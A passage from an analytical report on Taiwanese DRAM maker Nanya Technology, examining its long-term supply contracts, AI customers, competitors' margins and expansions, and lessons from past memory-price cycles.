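A slump in 2028 would therefore be unlikely to bankrupt Nanya. In the first quarter of 2025, when it was selling memory at a loss, its operations used only NT$1.8 billion of cash. A larger factory could lose more, but shareholders would bear most of the damage, because they would own an expensive factory that earned a poor return. The four investors would bear a tenth of the shareholders' losses.

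### How long-term agreements work

A long-term agreement commits the supplier to deliver a certain volume of memory and the customer to buy it. The price clause matters as much as the volume. It can fix the price for the whole term or let it float with the market, usually through a new negotiation each quarter. Some agreements let the price float but set a ceiling to protect the customer, a floor to protect the supplier, or both.

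Suppose a customer agrees to buy 100 units a quarter when the market price is NT$100 a unit, and the price then falls to NT$40. If the contract fixed the price at NT$100, the supplier still receives NT$10,000 a quarter. If the price floats with a floor of NT$60, the supplier receives NT$6,000. If it floats with no floor, the supplier receives NT$4,000, 60% less than before, even though the customer still buys all 100 units.

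The fixed price protects the supplier best, but it gives the customer the strongest reason to break the agreement. The customer is paying two and a half times as much as competitors who buy on the open market, and could lose business to them. Suppliers try to prevent a breach by charging penalties for memory the customer doesn't take, or by requiring a prepayment, which the customer gets back gradually through deductions from its bills. If the customer breaks the agreement, it loses whatever remains of the prepayment.

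A customer that walks away from a fixed-price contract loses its prepayment but can buy at the market price. Leaving aside penalties, lawsuits and the loss of a supplier, it saves money by walking away whenever the market price has fallen below the fixed price by a larger percentage than the customer has prepaid on its remaining purchases. A 20% prepayment is therefore enough to hold a customer through a 15% price fall, but far too small for a 60% fall. Mid-2025 prices were about a tenth of the recent level, so customers would have to prepay about 90% to protect Nanya against a full return to those prices.

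### What Nanya has disclosed

In July, Lee said that agreements covered 50% of Nanya's total capacity. Han reported that this figure included both short and long agreements. Nanya planned to convert more of the short ones into long ones, according to TrendForce. By October, the share had reached roughly 50–70%, with terms from three months to three years (林, 2026, *南亞科：Q4毛利率還會再成長 策略夥伴洽談入股搶產能*). Many customers with three-month contracts were still negotiating to extend them to three years or more.

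The 50–70% figure is hard to interpret because contract lengths vary. A three-month contract signed in October 2026 ends in January 2027, before Nanya has installed the machines in Fab 5A. If half of the contracted volume is on three-month terms, only 25–35% of capacity is contracted for longer. Nanya hasn't published the split between short and long contracts.

Larger producers reportedly have similar coverage, but apparently for longer. *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity* (Han, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who put the share of capacity under long-term agreements at about 50% for Kioxia, 60% for Micron and 70% for the two South Korean companies. Major manufacturers were extending their agreements from three years to five.

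No other terms of Nanya's supply agreements are public, including the volumes, prices, penalties and size of any prepayments. The company's accounts partly show what customers have prepaid, because money received in advance is a liability until Nanya delivers the goods. At the end of March 2026, the note on contract balances listed only money that customers owed Nanya, and the deposits it held as guarantees came to NT$63 million. Customers had therefore paid almost nothing in advance by then, although agreements signed since may be different.

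The third-quarter price jump came from old contracts expiring in June and the new quarterly contract price applying from July, 林 reported. If Nanya sold at about 77% of the market price in the second quarter, the old contracts cost it around NT$25 billion in revenue that quarter.

The change helped Nanya as prices rose, but quarterly pricing won't protect it if they fall. Nanya probably has more volume under contract than it did in July, but less certainty about the price of at least some of it.

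In July, a fifth strategic partner was possible. In October, Lee confirmed that some customers wanted to buy shares to secure capacity and that talks were continuing. Nanya no longer needs the money for 2027, so the main reason to issue more shares would be to bind a customer to Nanya. Existing shareholders should want a firm purchase commitment in return for giving up part of the company's future profits.

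### The AI customers

AI infrastructure made up more than 20% of Nanya's revenue, according to both the July and October accounts. The category covers servers, networking, storage and the chips that manage servers. Lee expected its share to rise between 2027 and 2029. Twenty percent of third-quarter revenue was about NT$27 billion, slightly more than 20% of revenue for the whole first half.

Nanya's customers include Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Intel and AMD, according to a report by the Taiwanese financial news site MoneyDJ that TrendForce cites. DIGITIMES's *南亞科LTA產能佔5成、擁美系AI大客戶 2027資本支出倍數跳增* (2026) also mentions large American AI customers in its headline. The list of names doesn't include purchase volumes, and a chip designer may test Nanya's memory with its processors but buy very little itself. Only 5% of Nanya's first-quarter revenue came from memory shipped to the United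 States, but the shipping destination is a poor guide to who ends up using the chips.

These customers are less likely than a small module maker to run out of money, but they have much more bargaining power than Nanya. A cut in spending on AI data centres would also hit most of them at once, and would reduce SanDisk's, Kioxia's and Solidigm's sales of server drives. Having several AI customers therefore makes Nanya less vulnerable to the failure of one of them, but does little to protect it from a fall in AI investment.

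### Do contracts remove the risk of a slump?

Some investors expect the agreements to support Nanya's future profits. In November, 三立新聞網 (SETN)'s *記憶體雜訊頻傳 台廠這2檔有撐* summarised a brokerage report that listed long-term contracts among the reasons to favour Nanya and its Taiwanese competitor Winbond. Lee made a broader argument in October, saying that producers around the world now mostly plan their capacity around long-term contracts, SETN reported. If they build only what customers have agreed to buy, the industry should be less likely to overbuild.

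The argument is reasonable as long as the contracts reflect what customers will use, but in a shortage they may not. A company that needs 100 units and fears receiving only half of what it orders might sign for 60 units with each of three suppliers. Together, the suppliers then see demand for 180 units and build factories to match. When the shortage ends, the customer has contracts for 80 more units than it needs and a strong reason to renegotiate with all three suppliers.

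Volume agreements did not keep Micron from losing money in the last downturn. In September 2021 Micron said that annual volume agreements covered more than three-quarters of its revenue, up from about a tenth five years earlier. Its revenue then fell by about half in the 2023 fiscal year, and it sold its memory at a gross loss. Those agreements ran for only a year and set volumes rather than prices. Today's longer agreements could do better, but only if they include firm prices or price floors.

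Firmer contracts have also failed in a related industry, because the customer couldn't pay. Hemlock Semiconductor, an American producer of silicon for solar cells, signed contracts in 2005 and 2006 with a subsidiary of the German company SolarWorld. The contracts set prices for years ahead, required prepayments and obliged the subsidiary to pay for unused volumes. The price of silicon later fell by more than 90%, and the subsidiary stopped buying. An American court enforced the contracts in 2016, ordering the subsidiary to pay Hemlock about US$793 million, but SolarWorld filed for insolvency the following year.

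A firm contract with Google or Microsoft would be worth more than Hemlock's because either company could pay. A supplier may still hesitate to sue such a large customer because it will want the next order. Many suppliers would rather accept a lower price in exchange for a longer contract.

Suppliers can fairly reply that customers have helped fund the new arrangements. The four investors paid for the equivalent of 23% of the first phase of Fab 5A, and they can't get that money back by cancelling orders. If memory prices collapse, their shares will lose value.

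SanDisk's 4% stake in Nanya is a weak incentive to honour its orders, because SanDisk keeps the shares whether or not it buys memory. If it cancelled orders and cost Nanya NT$10 billion of profit, SanDisk's share of the loss would be only about NT$0.4 billion, and it would keep everything it saved by buying elsewhere. A prepayment is a better deterrent because the customer forfeits it if it cancels, but Nanya held hardly any prepayments in March.

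Lee also said customer demand was assured for most of the capacity Nanya will add. He did not say how much of that demand was under signed contracts, and several of the longest agreements were still being negotiated. Even a three-year contract signed in October 2026 would end in October 2029, about two years after Fab 5A starts its first wafers and before the fab reaches full size.

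## What other memory makers' results and expansions show

Memory makers of every size earned very high margins in the second and third quarters of 2026, whether or not they sold HBM. Most of Nanya's 79.5% margin therefore came from the market, and a smaller part from Nanya's own situation.

Operating margin is the share of revenue left after research, sales and administrative costs as well as production costs, so it is always lower than gross margin. Only figures in the same column of this table are comparable.

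| Company | Gross margin, Q2 | Operating margin, Q2 | Gross margin, Q3 | Operating margin, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanya | 79.5% | 73.7% | 85.7% | – |
| Micron | 84.9% | 81.2% | 87.0% | 82.3% |
| SK hynix | – | 76% | – | 80% |
| Samsung's chip division | – | – | – | 72% |
| Winbond | 66.2% | – | above 70% | – |

Micron (2026) published the figures for its quarter from March to May, shown here as Q2. Its figures for the next quarter come from *美光第四财季业绩、下季指引均超预期* (2026), by the Chinese news agency 财联社. The 80% for SK hynix comes from Nam (2026), *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, and the growth rates in 杨 (2026), *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*, imply 76% for the quarter before.

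Nanya's gross margin was 5.4 percentage points below Micron's in the second quarter and 1.3 points below in the third. Micron's quarters end about a month earlier than Nanya's, so the comparison slightly favors Nanya while prices are rising. Nanya's second-quarter operating margin was within three points of the margin at SK hynix, a leading supplier of HBM.

Samsung's 72% operating margin, from Baburajan (2026), in *Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion*, understates how profitable its memory is, because it covers a division that also makes processors and chips for other companies. Memory brought in 140.7 trillion of the division's 147.1 trillion won of revenue, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*. Analysts cited by 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 엔비디아도 넘은 '영업익 100조'...2028년에도 좋다*, estimated that the other businesses lost about 1 trillion won. If so, memory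 earned about 107.5 trillion won, an operating margin of 76%. The analysts thought the margin on DRAM alone might have been more than 80%, with flash memory lowering the average.

Winbond, a Taiwanese maker of older memory, looks like the exception because it sells a wider range of chips. Winbond (2026) reported that DRAM made up 53% of its second-quarter revenue, flash 33%, and logic and other chips 14%. If the logic and other chips earned a gross margin of 35%, its memory would have earned about 71%. *Winbond profit surges 12-fold in 3Q26 as gross margin tops 70%* (Han, 2026) reports that the company's overall margin passed 70% in the third quarter.

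Nanya earns far less than larger memory makers with similar margins. Its operating profit in the second quarter was about US$1.9 billion, while Micron's in its nearest quarter was US$33.7 billion. The larger companies can therefore invest far more without borrowing.

### Why a company without HBM earned almost as much

Micron's results for its four business units show how little HBM contributed to margins in 2026. Its cloud memory unit sells HBM as well as conventional memory for the largest cloud companies.

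| Gross margin of Micron's units | March–May 2025 | March–May 2026 | June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud memory, including HBM | 58% | 83% | 83% |
| Other data-centre products | 38% | 87% | 90% |
| Phones and PCs | 24% | 87% | 90% |
| Cars and embedded devices | 26% | 79% | 84% |

The unit that includes HBM had by far the highest margin in the spring of 2025. Its margin had risen by 25 points by the summer of 2026, but the other units' margins had risen more, leaving it with the lowest. Memory for phones and PCs, which had a 24% margin a year earlier, had become more profitable per dollar of sales than memory for the AI companies whose demand caused the shortage.

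The likely reason is that HBM prices change less often than conventional DRAM prices. HBM buyers usually agree on prices about a year ahead, and the talks for 2026 began while buyers still had more bargaining power than sellers. Conventional DRAM prices reset every quarter or month, so they rose with the shortage. Because the cloud unit also sells conventional memory, the margin on HBM alone may have been lower than 83%.

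Nanya therefore lost little in 2026 by not making HBM. It avoided HBM's research costs and manufacturing risk and sold the kind of memory whose price rose fastest. This could change in 2027. According to *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026), Micron has contracts for most of its 2027 HBM and expects much higher HBM prices to narrow the profit gap with conventional DRAM.

Higher HBM prices would mostly help Nanya, because they would weaken the big manufacturers' incentive to move wafers back to conventional DRAM. The manufacturers have that incentive while conventional DRAM earns more than HBM, and moving wafers back would add to the supply of the memory that Nanya sells.

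### How much of the rise was particular to Nanya

Nanya's cost of goods fell from 121% of revenue in the second quarter of 2025 to 14% in the third quarter of 2026, a factor of 8.4. Micron's fell from 61% to 13% over almost the same period, a factor of 4.7. If Micron is a fair measure of the whole market, Nanya improved about 1.8 times as much as the market.

Micron is an imperfect comparison because it also sells flash and HBM, but other companies' prices show the same pattern. Samsung's average DRAM price rose 20% in the third quarter, according to a transcript of its results call, *三星电子财报会实录* (黄, 2026). Nanya's rose by more than 60%.

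Winbond's results support Lee's explanation that old contracts had held Nanya's price down. Winbond's average DRAM price roughly doubled in the second quarter, while Nanya's rose by a little over 60%. If Nanya started at the market price and Winbond's increase matched the market's, Nanya's price would have fallen to about 80% of the market price, close to the 77% that would explain its jump in the third quarter. The comparison is rough because part of Winbond's increase came from selling more expensive products.

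When prices were low in 2025, Micron still made a gross margin of 39%, while Nanya lost money on every bit it sold. That is a warning for Nanya, because high prices have hidden a weakness in its costs and products that was plain eighteen months ago.

### What the other companies are spending

Samsung expects to spend 76.8 trillion won (about US$57 billion) on its chip business in 2026, 29.3 trillion more than in 2025, according to the call transcript. The total covers DRAM, flash and processor factories, including a plant in Texas. Samsung had spent 52.8 trillion won by the end of September, 박 (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증*. Its memory lines ran at 100% of available time over those nine months, so running them harder can't produce much more memory.

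Micron's capital spending was about US$27.4 billion, after subtracting government grants, in the fiscal year that ended in early September 2026. In the last quarter of that year it spent US$10.8 billion, more than Nanya plans for the whole of 2027. Micron's chief executive has promised higher investment in the new fiscal year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Micron CEO bets fiscal 2027 tops a record 2026, raises capital spending* (2026). *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that SK hynix also expects to increase investment substantially in 2027.

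Winbond's 2026 budget is NT$42.1 billion, a record for the company, according to Borecraft's *Winbond’s specialty memory lines are sold out into 2027*, an AI-assisted digest of press reports.

Nanya's planned NT$200 billion is small compared with what the larger memory makers spend, but large for a firm of its size. If its revenue stays at the pace of the fourth quarter of 2026, the plan will take about 35% of its 2027 revenue. Capital spending took about 21% of Micron's revenue in fiscal 2026 and about 15% of revenue at Samsung's chip division in the first nine months of 2026. Nanya's revenue would have to rise further to bring its share down to theirs.

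### When the new factories will start

The table lists the main projects in rough order of date. A cleanroom date comes well before the first sale.

| Factory | Expected date | Main product |
|---|---|---|
| Winbond, Kaohsiung expansion | End of 2026 | Conventional DRAM |
| SK hynix, M15X | Full capacity by end of 2026 | HBM4 |
| Samsung, new line at P4 | Early 2027 | Mainly HBM4 |
| SK hynix, Yongin Y1 | First cleanroom in February 2027 | DRAM, including HBM |
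| Micron, Tongluo | More output from second half of 2027 | DRAM |
| Nanya, Fab 5A | First wafers in second half of 2027 | Conventional DRAM |
| Samsung, first P5 fab | Late 2028 | Several chip types |
| SK hynix, Yongin Y2 | First cleanroom in June 2029 | DRAM |
| Samsung, second P5 fab | 2029 or 2030 | Several chip types |

Micron's purchase at Tongluo is the clearest case of a company paying to save time. In January 2026 it signed a letter of intent to buy a factory there from the Taiwanese chipmaker Powerchip for US$1.8 billion, according to *Micron’s $1.8 billion acquisition boosts Powerchip shares*. The site has about 300,000 square feet of cleanroom. Although the building was finished, Micron still had to fit it out and expected it to add DRAM output only from the second half of 2027, more than a year later. Micron is also building in Idaho, and in December 2025 it expected the first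 wafers there in mid-2027.

The Korean companies' largest projects come later. TrendForce's *Memory Giants Race Ahead* (2026) reported that SK hynix's board had approved 35.2 trillion won for Yongin Y2, a DRAM-only factory, with construction to start in July 2027. Samsung's P5 consists of two factories that together could process about 600,000 wafers per month, according to Borecraft's *Samsung expands DRAM production capacity*. That figure covers HBM, conventional DRAM, flash and processors, so only part of it would be DRAM.

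TrendForce's *Samsung to Break Ground on KRW 6T Onyang HBM Fab in Sept* (2026) cites a Korean press report that large additions to supply will remain limited before 2028, because a new factory usually takes more than three years from construction to shipments. This favours Nanya, which has had a site under construction since 2022. But Fab 5A is due to reach 30,000 wafers per month in 2028, just as supply begins to loosen, so Nanya's head start gives it only a few months to sell while supply is scarce.

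### Nanya's 30,000 wafers in proportion

Samsung aimed to run 200,000 wafers per month on its newest DRAM process by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Plans 200K 1c DRAM Wafers/Month by 2026* (2025). That is about a third of its total, which would therefore be about 600,000. Samsung's share of DRAM revenue is 38.3%, so if every company earned the same revenue per wafer, the industry would run about 1.57 million wafers per month. The actual number is probably higher, since Samsung's newer products bring in more revenue per wafer than those of smaller companies.

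Nanya's 30,000 wafers would therefore add about 2% to the industry's capacity, equal to 5% of Samsung's. They are about a quarter of the 115,000 that Samsung expected from its P3 factory alone by the end of 2026. In 2022 Samsung was planning 70,000 DRAM wafers per month at P3, according to SemiMedia's *Samsung will expand the production capacity of DRAM and wafer foundry* (2022). Samsung later raised that plan by 45,000, which is more than Nanya's entire first target.

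Samsung, the largest DRAM producer, had a total capacity of 665,000 wafers per month in the third quarter of 2022. The more recent estimate of about 600,000 is rough, but Samsung apparently added little or no wafer capacity in the years before the shortage. It has now started to expand.

In March 2026, SemiWiki (2026) carried a report projecting that Samsung and SK hynix would each have cleanroom space for another 150,000 wafers per month once their next facilities are ready. The combined 300,000 wafers per month is ten times Nanya's target and about 19% of the industry estimate. A company with empty cleanroom space can add machines in months instead of waiting years for a building, though the space produces no memory until the machines are installed.

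### New HBM capacity and new conventional capacity

Much of the capacity that opens before 2028 will make HBM, which doesn't compete with Nanya's products. The biggest example is Samsung's new line at P4, which should reach 100,000 to 120,000 wafers per month by the first quarter of 2027, according to Borecraft's *Samsung’s P4 HBM pivot tightens the 2027 DRAM crunch* (2026). Mohammed, writing for Beebom Gadgets, put the increase at nearly 20% of Samsung's DRAM output and said it was mainly for HBM4.

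TrendForce, citing the Korean press, reported that Samsung planned to raise its HBM capacity from 170,000 to about 250,000 wafers per month by the end of 2026. If P4 adds 110,000 wafers per month and HBM takes another 80,000, Samsung gains only 30,000 for conventional DRAM, the same number as Nanya. This estimate is rough, because the dates of the two plans differ by a few months and Samsung is also converting old lines. But it suggests that a huge new factory can add very little DDR5, let alone DDR4.

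Samsung is adding some capacity for general-purpose DRAM at Hwaseong, where it is using idle cleanroom space to finish wafers. It also planned to convert a flash line there, with a capacity of 80,000 to 100,000 wafers per month, to the final stages of DRAM processing, according to Li and Chen in *Samsung reportedly exits 2D NAND*. Such a line completes wafers started in another building, so it removes a bottleneck but doesn't add many new wafers.

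董 reported that SK hynix's managers told analysts that more investment and factories do not mean more supply, because HBM takes more production resources and newer processes now bring smaller gains in bits. The argument is sound for HBM, but it applies only while the wafers stay in HBM, and SK hynix benefits if customers believe it.

HBM and DDR5 share production lines, so Samsung could move the additional 80,000 HBM wafers back to DDR5. That would add nearly three times Fab 5A's first target to the conventional market. Samsung would do so only if HBM orders fell, probably because AI companies had cut their spending, which would also reduce demand for server DDR5 and solid-state drives. HBM expansion is harmless or even helpful to Nanya during the boom, but in a slump it could suddenly add a large supply of competing memory.

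### Does CXMT compete with Nanya?

CXMT competes more directly with Nanya than Samsung or SK hynix do, because it sells mostly conventional DRAM and its range covers most of Nanya's. It makes DDR4 and DDR5 for computers and LPDDR4X and LPDDR5 for phones, including every type of memory planned for Fab 5A. In 2024, CXMT's growing output of DDR4 and LPDDR4X helped push down the prices of those products while Nanya was making losses.

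The two companies also have similar technical limits. Export controls prevent CXMT from buying EUV scanners, and American rules restrict the other equipment it can get for advanced DRAM. These limits hold it back in the newest memory, where it would compete with Samsung, and leave it more capacity for the kinds that Nanya sells.

Counterpoint put CXMT's share of the DRAM market at 9% in the third quarter of 2026, nearly twice its share a year earlier. Total DRAM revenue rose 369% in that year, so CXMT's must have risen about ninefold. Market-wide contract prices rose roughly fivefold, which suggests that CXMT also shipped substantially more DRAM, though a better product mix may explain part of the difference.

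In December 2025, CXMT applied to list its shares in Shanghai and raise 29.5 billion yuan (about US$4.2 billion) for better production lines, new processes and research. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was US$7.34 billion. Money is therefore unlikely to limit its expansion, and access to equipment matters more.

There are two reasons to expect less direct competition between CXMT and Nanya. First, CXMT has been moving towards DDR5 and newer phone memory, and the trade press reported in 2025 that it would wind down much of its DDR4, although high DDR4 prices now give it a good reason to keep some lines making it. Second, Nanya's American customers, such as Cisco and SanDisk, may avoid a Chinese supplier that new trade restrictions could cut off.

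Neither reason gives Nanya much protection in Asia. About half of its first-quarter revenue came from memory shipped to Hong Kong and mainland China, where buyers have fewer political reasons to avoid CXMT, although some of those chips go on to other countries. CXMT can also affect Nanya without taking its customers, because if Chinese phone and PC makers buy more from CXMT, they need less from Samsung and Micron, which then have more memory to offer other buyers.

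Winbond, the other close competitor, planned to raise capacity at Kaohsiung from 15,000 to 24,000 wafers per month and roughly double its bit output there by the end of 2026. The expansion is much smaller than Fab 5A but comes more than a year earlier, and Winbond sells DDR4 to many of the same kinds of customers as Nanya. Winbond is also developing a customised stacked memory for AI devices and plans volume production in 2027, so Nanya will have competition there too.

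### Why every company expands at once

SK hynix expects that the DRAM demand the market can meet will grow by around 25% in 2027. Manufacturers are selling everything they make, so this is close to a forecast of supply. At that rate, the industry would add as much memory in a month as Fab 5A's first 30,000 wafers will add in total.

A simplified market shows why companies build anyway. Suppose the industry sells 100 units at NT$100 each, and every 2% of extra supply lowers the price by 10% if demand doesn't change. This assumption is mild, since Gartner's forecast of a 125% price rise from a 6.3% undersupply would imply a drop about twice as large. The table shows how each of three companies' revenue changes if it alone adds two units.

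| Company | Units sold | Revenue before | Revenue after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanya | 2, then 4 | NT$200 | NT$360 |
| CXMT | 9, then 11 | NT$900 | NT$990 |
| Samsung | 38, then 40 | NT$3,800 | NT$3,600 |

Nanya gains NT$160 because it doubles its sales by adding two units, and the price drop affects only the two it already sold. Samsung loses NT$200 by adding the same number because it gets less for the 38 it already sold. In this example, companies with less than 18% of the market gain from expanding, and larger ones lose. Samsung has told investors that it matches investment to customer demand, as one would expect from a company with its market share.

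Restraint by the largest producers supports prices only if the others don't make up the missing supply. Demand is growing, and a company that doesn't expand will lose customers to one that does. Suppose everyone expands, Nanya doubles its output, and total supply rises 25% to 125 units. If demand also grows 25%, the price stays at NT$100. If demand grows 20%, there is about 4% too much memory and the price drops by a fifth. If demand grows only 10%, the price halves.

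In that last case, Nanya sells four units at about NT$51 and earns NT$203, about the same as it earned from two units before it built the factory. Without the factory it would earn only NT$110, because everyone else's expansion would have lowered the price anyway. Building still looks better to Nanya's board if the extra revenue covers the factory's cost. The same reasoning leads CXMT and Winbond to build, and if they all do, every new factory may earn less than its owner expected.

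Long-term contracts could soften this result, and the larger companies have stronger ones. SK hynix has agreements with 14 major customers, usually for five years, covering more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. The agreements include deposits and an agreed price range, 董 reported. Micron's long-term liabilities under customer contracts rose from US$0.57 billion to US$12.9 billion in one quarter, according to 财联社, which suggests its customers have begun paying large sums in advance.

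Those agreements protect SK hynix and Micron, but may make a glut worse for everyone else. If customers have to take half their memory at agreed prices, they will cut their other purchases first. Nanya sells part of its output on three-month contracts, which customers can decline to renew.

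## What past cycles and current forecasts suggest

Prices collapsed after each of the last three DRAM booms, and Nanya lost money in two of the three slumps. The longest slump ran from 2007 to 2012 and almost wiped out the company's equity. Fab 5A will not reach volume production until 2028, so the fab's returns depend heavily on whether another slump comes and how far prices fall.

### Why DRAM prices swing

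Shortages and gluts can both last for years. A new factory takes years to build, which prolongs a shortage. Once it is finished, running it costs little compared with building it, so its owner keeps it running even at a loss, which prolongs a glut.

In 2008, a common 1-gigabit chip cost about US$1 to make, excluding depreciation. Suppose depreciation added US$0.50. At a price of US$1.20, the manufacturer would report a loss of US$0.30 per chip but still take in US$0.20 more cash than it spent. If it stopped production, it would lose that cash and still have the depreciation, so it had little reason to stop until the price fell below US$1. Tom's Hardware's *Report Paints Depressing Sales Numbers For DRAM Makers* cites a research firm that called this a "vicious cycle", in which companies run at full output to pay for past spending, pushing the price down further.

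DRAM is also standardised. A DDR4 chip from one company does much the same job as one from another, so buyers can switch to whichever supplier is cheapest, and when one supplier cuts its price, the others soon follow.

When prices fall, manufacturers try to cut their cost per bit, which makes a glut worse. *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle* (Jeho Lee, 2015), a study of the industry from 2006 to 2014, describes how companies losing money hurried to adopt newer processes. Moving from a 70- to a 60-nanometre process gave about 30% more memory from the same wafer. That was sensible for each company, but when they all did it, total output jumped and the price fell again.

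Customers add to the swings by building up stock when they expect higher prices and using it up when they expect lower ones, so their orders rise and fall more than their use of memory. Cuts in investment also take time to reduce supply. In January 2019, when Nanya was halving its capital spending, Pei-Ing Lee said the effect on supply might not appear until the second or third quarter, according to 凌, in *Nanya*.

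### Nanya's results in the three cycles

Amounts are in billions of New Taiwan dollars.

| Year | Revenue | Net profit or loss | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 42.5 | −20.8 | −49% |
| 2010 | 56.5 | −15.1 | −27% |
| 2011 | 36.7 | −39.9 | −109% |
| 2012 | – | −36.0 | – |
| 2018 | 84.7 | 39.4 | 46% |
| 2019 | 51.7 | 9.8 | 19% |
| 2024 | 34.1 | −5.1 | −15% |
| 2025 | 66.6 | 6.6 | 10% |

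The figures for 2009 and 2010 come from Taipei Times, for 2011 from DIGITIMES, and for 2012 from Lien's *Nanya, Inotera post combined losses of over NT$51 billion in 2012*. Nanya Technology (2020) published those for 2018 and 2019. The last two rows come from TechPowerUp and Quartr's *Nanya Technology (2408) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026).

Nanya lost about NT$112 billion from 2009 to 2012, more than half of what it earned in the following thirteen years. In 2011 its loss was larger than its revenue.

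### The glut of 2007 to 2012

The glut began with a shortage in 2006. Samsung had moved some DRAM lines to flash memory, much as manufacturers have recently moved wafers to HBM, and PC sales were stronger than PC makers had forecast. In the last quarter of that year, Nanya had an operating margin of 28%, and Powerchip, another Taiwanese DRAM maker, had one of 43%. Those margins were excellent at the time, though well below the 73.7% Nanya earned in the second quarter of 2026.

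Manufacturers expected demand to keep growing because Microsoft was about to release Windows Vista, which industry experts thought would at least double the memory in an average PC. They expanded quickly, often with borrowed money. Jeho Lee reports that Taiwanese lenders provided local DRAM makers with about US$25 billion. Then many consumers and companies put off buying Vista or avoided it altogether.

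By April 2007, contract prices had dropped close to the cash cost of production. Most companies kept to their investment plans anyway, and Samsung's DRAM output in the second quarter was 31% higher than a year earlier. The press called this a "chicken game" because each company seemed to be waiting for the others to give way. Powerchip went from a record quarterly profit of NT$15.3 billion at the end of 2006 to a loss of NT$14.1 billion a year later, according to Taipei Times (2008).

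The price of a 1-gigabit DRAM chip fell from US$2.29 to US$0.58 during 2008, according to TrendForce's *Major events in the 2008 DRAM industry* (2009). The low was less than the cost of testing and packaging alone, which was US$0.60–0.70. The industry lost more than US$8 billion in the first three quarters. In November, a Taiwanese research body forecast that the island's major DRAM makers would lose NT$112.5 billion that year, or 72% of their revenue, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged Nanya Technology*.

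*The DRAM crash of 2008* argues that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the crash, since hardly anyone foresaw the financial crisis. This is only partly convincing. The crisis made the slump much deeper, but prices had already fallen close to cash cost in the spring of 2007, more than a year before the worst of it.

Manufacturers finally began cutting production in September 2008, and the Taiwanese companies cut the most. In March 2009 Nanya was using 40% of its capacity and Powerchip 23%, while Samsung was using 89% and Micron 100%. A small producer can therefore have much of the idle capacity in a glut that larger companies helped to create.

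Two large manufacturers failed. Qimonda, Nanya's former German partner, filed for bankruptcy in January 2009. Elpida of Japan received public money that year but filed for bankruptcy protection in February 2012 with debts of US$5.6 billion. Micron later bought it.

Government help probably made the glut last longer. Taiwan prepared a NT$100 billion fund for its DRAM makers, and Hynix's creditors gave the South Korean company US$550 million. A glut ends sooner if the weakest factories close, but no government wanted its own to close. Memory matters even more to governments now, so a future glut could easily last longer for the same reason.

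Prices recovered briefly in 2009. In 2011, according to Evertiq, the industry produced 50% more DRAM and the average price fell 50%, so revenue dropped by about a quarter. Every manufacturer except Samsung lost money, even though customers bought far more memory than the year before.

By October 2012, Nanya's book value (its assets minus its debts) had fallen to NT$0.12 a share. Taipei Times reported that the company would sell new shares and gradually leave the market for PC and server memory. Nanya's president at the time, Charles Kau, said it could no longer compete with Samsung. Pei-Ing Lee was then the company's spokesman, so he has seen firsthand how a long glut can hurt Nanya.

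### The peak of 2018 and the fall of 2019

Nanya stayed profitable in the next slump, earning NT$9.8 billion in 2019 even though its average price fell by a percentage in the high forties and its gross margin dropped from 55.0% to 31.9%.

Wang (2019), in *Nanya plans to halve capital spending*, reported that demand had plunged in the last quarter of 2018 amid worries about the world economy and the trade dispute between the United States and China. SK hynix had a record year in 2018, with an operating margin of 52%, according to StorageNewsletter's *SK Hynix* (2019). In the first quarter of 2019, its average DRAM price fell 27% and its operating margin was 20%, TechPowerUp reported. SK hynix attributed the decline partly to caution among server customers.

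Companies cut investment much sooner than in 2007. Samsung slowed its equipment purchases in the last quarter of 2018, and SEMI's *Dark clouds appear in sunny skies* forecast a 35% drop in equipment spending at South Korean chip factories in 2019. Nanya's capital spending fell from NT$29.4 billion in 2017 to NT$20.4 billion in 2018 and NT$5.5 billion in 2019. According to DIGITIMES, the company had planned to spend NT$10.6 billion in 2019 but lowered that to about NT$7 billion in April.

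Falling costs also protected Nanya's gross margin. Its cost of goods fell 8% in 2019 while shipments rose by a low-teens percentage, so each bit cost about 17% less to make. If the cost per bit had stayed the same, the gross margin would have been about 17% instead of 31.9%.

Nanya could cut capital spending so deeply in 2019 because its heaviest spending was already over. Cutting would be harder in 2027, when it will be in the middle of its largest investment ever, with machines on order and a half-equipped factory that earns nothing until it is finished.

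### The slump of 2022 to 2025

The third slump was milder than the first, but it lasted longer for Nanya than for its larger rivals. Han and Shen report in *Nanya swings to loss in 4Q22* that the company's revenue fell 27.8% in the last quarter of 2022 and that it lost NT$1.15 billion, its first quarterly loss in ten years. Nanya cut production by up to 20% in 2023, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Nanya*.

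The losses lasted eleven quarters. In the last quarter of 2024, Nanya's gross margin was still minus 10.6%, meaning it spent about NT$111 to make memory it sold for NT$100. AI companies were already buying large amounts of HBM by then, but that did little for Nanya because it was selling DDR4. DDR4 was plentiful, and CXMT was making more of it.

Nanya was never close to failing this time. Its book value was NT$53.27 a share at the end of 2024, compared with NT$0.12 in 2012. At the end of 2025, it had NT$38.5 billion more cash than debt.

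### Is this shortage different?

Earlier cycles weaken all four of the usual arguments for a longer boom: AI demand, the small number of producers, binding contracts and slow construction. Each argument still has some merit.

AI demand is better established than the demand that manufacturers expected from Vista, because cloud companies are already paying for the memory. But strong demand has not always kept prices up. Customers took 50% more memory in 2011 than in 2010, and the price still halved because supply grew faster. Server demand was also real in 2018, but those customers then helped bring prices down by ordering less for just a few quarters. Nanya's losses in 2024 are another reason for caution, because the memory it makes was in surplus that year even though AI spending was growing quickly.

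For the change to last for Nanya, AI would have to keep large manufacturers away from conventional DRAM or use a great deal of it directly. Both were happening in 2026, but neither is guaranteed in 2028, when manufacturers will have more factory space and can choose again what to make.

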